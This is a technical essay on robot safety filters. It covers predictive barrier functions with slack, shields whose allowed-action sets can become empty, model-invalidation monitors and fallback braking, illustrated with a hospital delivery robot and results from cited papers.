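A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead instead of checking one input at a time, as a barrier constraint does. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a basic version. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of N inputs that keeps every predicted state within its limits and ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first input is closest to the requested input, applies that first input and plans again.

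If the model is exact and one such plan exists, another will exist at the next step, because the robot can follow the rest of the old plan and then use the known controller. But an unexpected shove can move the robot to a state from which no plan works. Robust versions allow for shoves up to a chosen size, but a larger one causes the same failure.

A simple repair is for the filter to first find the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, then choose the input closest to the requested one without exceeding that slack. This prevents the filter from adding slack to follow the request more closely. But the robot may never return to a state where it needs no slack, because the rest of the old plan can need as much slack at the next step as the whole plan did before.

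Wabersich and Zeilinger change the first problem so that the total has to fall. Write c(x) ≤ 0 for the limits on the state and h(x) ≤ 0 for the terminal safe set. Their filter minimizes

α · ξ_N + Σ ‖ξᵢ‖, with the sum over i = 0, …, N − 1,

subject to c(xᵢ) ≤ −Δᵢ + ξᵢ and h(x_N) ≤ ξ_N, with no slack below zero.

The margins Δᵢ start at zero and increase along the plan, so the limits are stricter for later states. Suppose the margins increase by 0.5 centimetres per step and the predicted position three steps ahead needs 2 centimetres of slack. One step later, the same position is only two steps ahead, so its limit is looser and it needs 1.5 centimetres. For the end of the plan, the function h is itself a barrier function with the sign reversed, so some input always lowers it outside the terminal set but within a certain region.

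The paper proves that the minimized total is then also a barrier function. From any state where this total is below a certain level, the robot converges to states where it needs no slack. The proof assumes an exact and continuous model, bounded sets of inputs and states, a valid function h whose safe set fits inside the tightened limits, a large enough weight α, and no further disturbances during the recovery.

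Convergence may take a long time, and the robot may break its limits on the way. The total falls at every step, so no violation during the recovery can exceed its starting value, which may be large. A brief departure from a lane may be acceptable, but a few centimetres of slack in the distance to a patient could mean contact, so the hospital robot's soft limit would have to lie well away from the patient.

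Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their method on an unstable system with two state variables and on a simulated car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line, and the filter predicted 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, ahead. Sample runs from the edge of the recovery region all returned to the safe set. The filter had the correct dynamics in these tests, so they don't show how well it recovers if a robot brakes differently than the model predicts.

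*FastBridge* (2026) switches a drone to a certified backup controller that brings it to a collision-free hover. *FAITH* (2026), which has no such certificate, minimizes the predicted peak harm when its learned set of safe actions is empty. This can lead to a different choice from minimizing total slack, which would favour one violation of 10 centimetres over three of 4 centimetres, even though the single violation has a higher peak.

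### Counting the steps that needed slack

A filter with slack always returns an input, so the designer has to check the slack to find out how often the original constraint was violated. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a "slack rate", the share of steps with positive slack, for learning agents in standard benchmark environments. If the penalty on slack is squared, this rate also includes steps where the filter violated the constraint even though another input would have met it.

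*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows that counting the steps with active slack can reveal a problem even when the filter always finds a solution. The researchers removed a constraint that kept a vehicle's filter from requesting more sideways acceleration than the tyres could deliver. The filter still found a solution at every step, but the share of steps with active slack rose from 0.16% to 2.77%. The lowest barrier value fell from 0.29 to −0.05, so the vehicle left its learned safe set.

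A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that counted infeasible steps and was clearly run on a physical robot. The closest match to the hospital example is *VertexCBF* (2026), which tested a delivery robot in ten trials among pedestrians. Its filter uses slack because the robot's sensors may detect a new pedestrian too late for any permitted input to satisfy the constraint. The barrier value briefly became negative, but the robot completed every trial without a collision. Ten trials are too few to show that collisions are rare, because a robot that collided in a quarter of its trials would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without one.

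In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew through a hallway full of obstacles. It met all the original constraints throughout, but its combined barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. *FAITH* tested its filter on a humanoid robot that had to avoid boxes while recovering from a push, but reported no safety statistics for these demonstrations.

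Even a complete count of failed steps would mix several causes. A pedestrian may have stepped out too close, the barrier function may have been too strict, or the filter may have had too little data. Researchers could distinguish some of these causes by checking each failed step again without the allowance for uncertainty. If an input then passes, more data could help. If none does, they could calculate whether maximum braking would have stopped the robot in time. Both checks rely on the robot's model, so they can mislead if the model is wrong.

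## An empty set as evidence that the model is wrong

The robot's model needs a separate test, which examines a set of models instead of a set of actions. The designer's assumptions define this set, for example as all models whose probabilities lie within certain intervals. If no model in the set could plausibly have produced what the robot observed, the assumptions are wrong. Engineers call this model invalidation.

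An empty set of allowed actions doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because real danger can also cause it. But it can still be evidence against the model, and that evidence is stronger when the shield tolerates less risk.

### Shields that rule out every violation

Under a shield that tolerates no risk, a robot that starts in the winning region and takes only permitted actions should always have another permitted action available. If it has none, at least one assumption must be false. The environment may have done something the abstraction excludes, a sensor may have misreported the state, or the motors may not have carried out the command.

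Suppose the controller of Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank opens the valve at 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield permits it. If the level is 96 after one second, three litres came in, although the abstraction allows at most two. The valve must stay open for two more seconds and could let in another four litres, so no action is certain to keep the tank below 100. A shield that listed only safe actions would list none, and either the abstraction or the sensor must be wrong.

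The same three-litre rise at a level of 50 would contradict the abstraction just as clearly, but would leave plenty of safe actions. An empty allowed set therefore reveals the error only when the tank is nearly full, whereas a program that compared every rise with the two-litre limit would catch it in both cases.

### Shields that accept some risk

Under a probabilistic shield, bad luck can empty the allowed set even if the model is correct, but a designer can bound how often that should happen. The bound below is a new derivation rather than a result from a paper on shields, though it uses the same reasoning as Markov's inequality.

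Suppose that, under the model, the robot's total probability of a violation during the run is at most p. Let q be the probability that it ever reaches a safe state whose lowest risk exceeds θ. From such a state, the robot has more than a θ chance of a violation whatever it does next. Its total probability of a violation is therefore at least qθ. Since the total is at most p,

q ≤ p / θ.

With p = 0.01 and θ = 0.2, a correct model leads to such a state in at most 5% of runs.

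The bound has three conditions:

- p must cover the whole run, like the limit of a budget shield and unlike a threshold for each decision.
- The lowest risk and p must cover the same period. If the shield always looks h steps ahead, p must include violations up to h steps after the run ends.
- The risks must come from one model, fixed before the run, with no margin for error. A robust budget shield is an exception, because its limit and its lowest risks both use the worst case. The bound then holds under every model in the set.

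The bound is weak when θ is close to p. In the toy corridor, suppose the run is a single driving step from the clear state, and the robot then acts as safely as possible for five more steps. The total risk is about 0.02, so with θ = 0.05 the bound is 40%. The actual probability of an empty set is 20%, even though the model is exact.

A bound of 5% also does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be wrong. Suppose one model in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong model leads to a high-risk state in half of all runs. After one such run, the probability that the model is wrong is at least 9%. After two in a row, it is at least 50%. It is therefore reasonable to examine the model after one such run and to replace it after several in a row.

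### A monitor that lifts the shield

Testing the model directly can give an earlier warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a learning agent that checks each observed step against the equations behind its safety proof. The proof comes from KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control software with physical motion. ModelPlex turns the proven model into two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the model allows an action in the current state, and the model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the equations of motion.

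The equations for a coasting vehicle require a constant speed and a distance equal to speed multiplied by time. A hospital robot that coasts at 1 metre per second for half a second must move exactly 0.5 metres. If it measures 0.48 metres, the model monitor raises an alarm. Real sensors are never exact, so a practical model needs a tolerance. Fulton and Platzer note that some monitors are conservative and give false alarms.

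While the transitions fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor. After an alarm, it may take any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the restrictions came from a model that has just failed, so the proof no longer supports them. The agent then tries to return to states that the model describes correctly. The shield resumes as soon as one transition fits the model again.

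This design has only one model, so there is no other to switch to after an alarm. Fulton and Platzer treat an empty allowed set separately. Their program assumes that the set is never empty, and their formal definition ends the run if it is. In a footnote, they remark that models without a guaranteed action are "often broken". A designer can act on that remark before the robot moves, but it doesn't specify what a robot already in motion should do.

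They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In a second version, a disturbance changed the distance between the cars by two units on 5% of steps.

| Environment | Agent | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
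| With disturbances | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored car rarely crashed, but from 96% of the starting states it lost the car in front. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent, during an alarm, for getting closer to states that the model describes. With disturbances on half of all steps, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

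The experiments don't compare lifting the shield with leaving it on. With disturbances on 5% of steps, the shield was probably active most of the time, so the low number of crashes may have little to do with what the agent did after an alarm. In a hospital, lifting the whole shield would be reckless, because even if a slippery floor makes the robot's braking equation wrong, the model is still right that driving into a patient causes a collision.

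### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the agent a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, the agent discards the candidates that don't fit the last transition, then chooses only from actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. The candidates may differ in a parameter, such as braking strength, or in how an obstacle moves. Fulton and Platzer generate them before the run with procedures that change a model and its proof together.

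If one of the candidates is accurate, the agent never discards it and never enters an unsafe state. The agent can narrow down the candidates faster by choosing safe actions for which they predict different results. If every wrong candidate can be exposed by a safe action in every state, only the accurate one eventually remains.

Discarding a candidate is an ordinary part of learning here, and usually gives the robot more freedom. But if no candidate remains, the assumption that one of them was accurate must be false. The printed algorithm has no rule for this case. It permits an action if every remaining candidate classifies it as safe, and when there are no candidates, every action meets that condition. The shield therefore allows everything, as in the 2018 design, but here only as a side effect of how the condition is written.

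Suppose the hospital robot's candidate models have braking strengths of 60%, 80% and 100% of normal, and the true figure is 70%. With exact monitors, a single braking step contradicts all three models, and the shield then allows the robot to do anything. Yet the 60% model would have kept it safe, because the real brakes are stronger than that. The designer could keep using the most pessimistic model to choose actions even after the data have shown it to be inaccurate.

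Too many candidates can cause the opposite problem. If a person ahead may step left or right, one candidate may require the robot to swerve right and another to swerve left, so no action is safe under both. The theory rules this out by assuming that some action always passes. A single bad measurement can also permanently remove the accurate candidate, and the robot gets no warning if other candidates remain.

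In the main experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method caused no crashes and earned more reward than the 2018 method, which caused 204. The 2018 method probably did badly because the error affected nearly every step, so its model monitor would have failed almost constantly and left the agent without a shield.

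In another experiment, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored all the candidate models at the start of each part of the drive, since a model that failed at the intersection might be needed at the crosswalk. The method is meant for sets that contain an accurate model, and the experiments don't test what happens without one.

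### Proofs with adjustable bounds

Feng and colleagues use continuous ranges instead of a list of candidates. In one of their examples, a train responds imperfectly to commands:

actual acceleration = g · command + d,

where g and d are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on g and an upper bound on d. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can always brake at a rate of at least

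(lower bound on g) · B − (upper bound on d).

For the hospital robot with B = 1 metre per second squared, initial bounds of 0.7 on g and 0.1 on d give a guaranteed braking rate of 0.6, so the robot needs up to 0.83 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 and the maximum stopping distance falls to 0.56 metres, so the robot may drive closer to people.

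The designer proves the shield safe once, for all values of the bounds. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The proof also shows that at least one action is available whenever the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant hold. So if a robot started correctly and later has no permitted action, at least one assumption or bound is false.

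Because the measurements are noisy, any bound could be wrong. Each update uses part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, typically something like one in a million for the whole run. The policy that decides which measurements to combine cannot see their values, because otherwise the agent could pick the favourable ones and make its brakes look better than they are.

If a command fails the check, the shield replaces it with a fallback action such as full braking, which the designer has proved safe under the same assumptions as the check. The shield has no general test of those assumptions. Suppose the robot drives onto a wet floor and its true g drops from 1 to 0.65. The lower bound on g stays at 0.95, because the algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one. The robot still relies on a stopping distance of 0.56 metres, although it now needs at least 0.77.

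New measurements could reveal the problem by lowering the upper bound on g to, say, 0.75, which can't be correct if the lower bound of 0.95 is. The printed algorithm doesn't compare the two bounds, but doing so would take almost no computation. If the assumptions hold and the total error allowance is one in a million, the bounds will cross with a probability of at most one in a million. Crossed bounds would therefore be far stronger evidence that the model is wrong than the 5% result for probabilistic shields.

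Feng and colleagues tested their shields in simulation, with three training runs per setting. The return is the total reward after training. The last column shows results for a shield whose bounds never tighten.

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Training crashes, adaptive shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
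| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 103 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield prevented every crash with a small loss of reward, and tightening the bounds helped in every task. The guarantee requires an environment that matches the assumptions, so these results support using the shield in such environments but provide little evidence about how it would handle a floor that suddenly becomes wet.

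The aircraft task also suggests a way to avoid ruling out every model. The agent has one model in which the other aircraft follows the standard avoidance rules and another in which it may do the worst it can. The agent assumes the worst until its observations show that the other pilot is following the rules. Almost any behaviour fits the worst-case model, so the data are unlikely to rule out both.

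### When no parameter value fits

The crossed bounds are a simple case of set-membership identification, which keeps every parameter value consistent with the measurements, given a limit on the measurement error. Suppose the hospital robot's full braking rate is constant and lies between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared, and each measurement is off by at most 0.1.

| Braking test | Measured rate | Rates that fit this test | Rates that fit all tests |
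|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | none |

No constant rate explains both tests. The floor may have become wet, the load may have changed, or the sensor may be worse than the designer assumed. Averaging the two measurements would give 0.85, which looks normal. Linearly updating intervals would also move towards the new data without raising an alarm.

Whether the set is empty depends on how much the designer lets the model vary. If the braking rate may change by 0.15 between tests, the first test allows rates from 0.75 to 1.25 in the second. Rates from 0.75 to 0.8 now fit both measurements, so there is no alarm. Allowing more variation makes the model harder to refute, but the shield must then guard against a wider range of dangers.

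*Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) extends this test to systems that have many variables and switch between several modes, such as the heating in a large building. A program looks for any combination of states, modes, parameter values and measurement errors that would explain the data. If none exists, the model is invalid. The designer doesn't have to list the possible faults in advance.

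Without a description of the fault, the program has to check the entire record, which keeps growing. Harirchi and Ozay show when a shorter record is enough. They call a fault T-detectable if no series of T measurements could come from both the normal system and the faulty one. If a T-detectable fault lasts, checking only the latest T measurements catches it within T steps.

Suppose the robot's normal braking rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 and each measurement can be off by up to 0.1, so normal measurements lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If the rate on a wet floor is between 0.5 and 0.65, measurements there lie between 0.4 and 0.75, so one braking test is always enough to detect the change. If the wet rate can be as high as 0.75, no number of tests guarantees detection, because every measurement could be 0.1 too high, and a constant reading of 0.85 also fits a normal rate of 0.9. The robot must also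 brake for the change to be detected, since weak brakes look the same as good ones while it cruises.

Probabilistic models need a statistical version of the test. In the budget-shield example, the robot reached state 2 on 30 of 100 attempts. If the model were correct, the probability of reaching it 30 or more times would be at most 1.1%. That figure holds for a single test, so a robot that repeats the test after every attempt needs a method for continuous checking, such as the confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues.

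### Optimistic models that raise no alarm

An overly optimistic model may never produce an empty allowed set. If the model assigns zero probability to anyone stepping out of a doorway, the computed risk of driving past at full speed is zero, and the robot has permitted actions right up to the collision. Empty allowed sets therefore can't be relied on as the only warning that the model is wrong.

Testing the model directly helps, but the test can reveal an error only once the robot has data that contradict the model. If somebody walks out of a doorway once in 500 steps on average, the robot has an 82% chance of completing 100 steps without seeing it happen. The first observation that contradicts the model may also be the accident itself. The robot can test its own brakes in an empty corridor, but it can't reasonably provoke patients into walking out of doorways.

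The designer can instead begin with a wider set of models, including some in which people do step out. The shield then stays cautious until the data rule those models out. To rule out a rate of one in 500 steps with 95% confidence, the robot needs about 1,500 steps in which nobody steps out. This protects against the optimistic error, but the shield's allowed set will be empty more often while those models remain.

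### False alarms

A monitor that stops the robot too often is useless in a busy hospital. If it checks the model once a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand, the robot would stop needlessly about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. In Fulton and Platzer's 2018 design, a false alarm is worse than a needless stop because it removes a shield that was working correctly.

Requiring several failed checks reduces the problem. If the false alarms are independent, three of them within 20 checks would occur only about once in 200 shifts. In practice they may cluster, for example where the floor is uneven. Waiting for the third failure also takes at least two more seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels two metres. The robot would avoid most of this travel if it slowed down after one failure and stopped for inspection after three.

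Harirchi and Ozay discuss another way to limit false alarms, in which a program replaces the exact set of normal behaviours with a larger, simpler one. If the model is correct, the system's normal behaviour always lies inside the larger set, so there are no false alarms. But some faulty behaviours also lie inside that set, and the program misses them.

### Acting after an alarm

A robot whose model has been refuted still has to move, brake or stand still, and it needs some model to choose between them. The alarm should therefore change which model the robot uses for its fallback. A designer can keep a wide set of models in reserve and have the robot switch to it when the normal set no longer fits the data.

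In the braking example, the robot could discard the first test and keep only the second, which leaves a braking rate between 0.6 and 0.8. Its worst-case stopping distance from 1 metre per second then rises from 0.56 to 0.83 metres. With a patient 0.7 metres away, braking passed the shield's check before the alarm, but under the corrected model no action passes, so the allowed set is empty.

The robot should then brake as hard as it can, since that gives the shortest stopping distance at any braking rate in the range. The choice is harder if full braking might lock the wheels on a wet floor and make the robot slide. Full braking is then best under one model and gentle braking under another. The robot has less than a second to act, which is too little time to collect the data that would show which model is right, so the designer has to decide beforehand which one the fallback will use.
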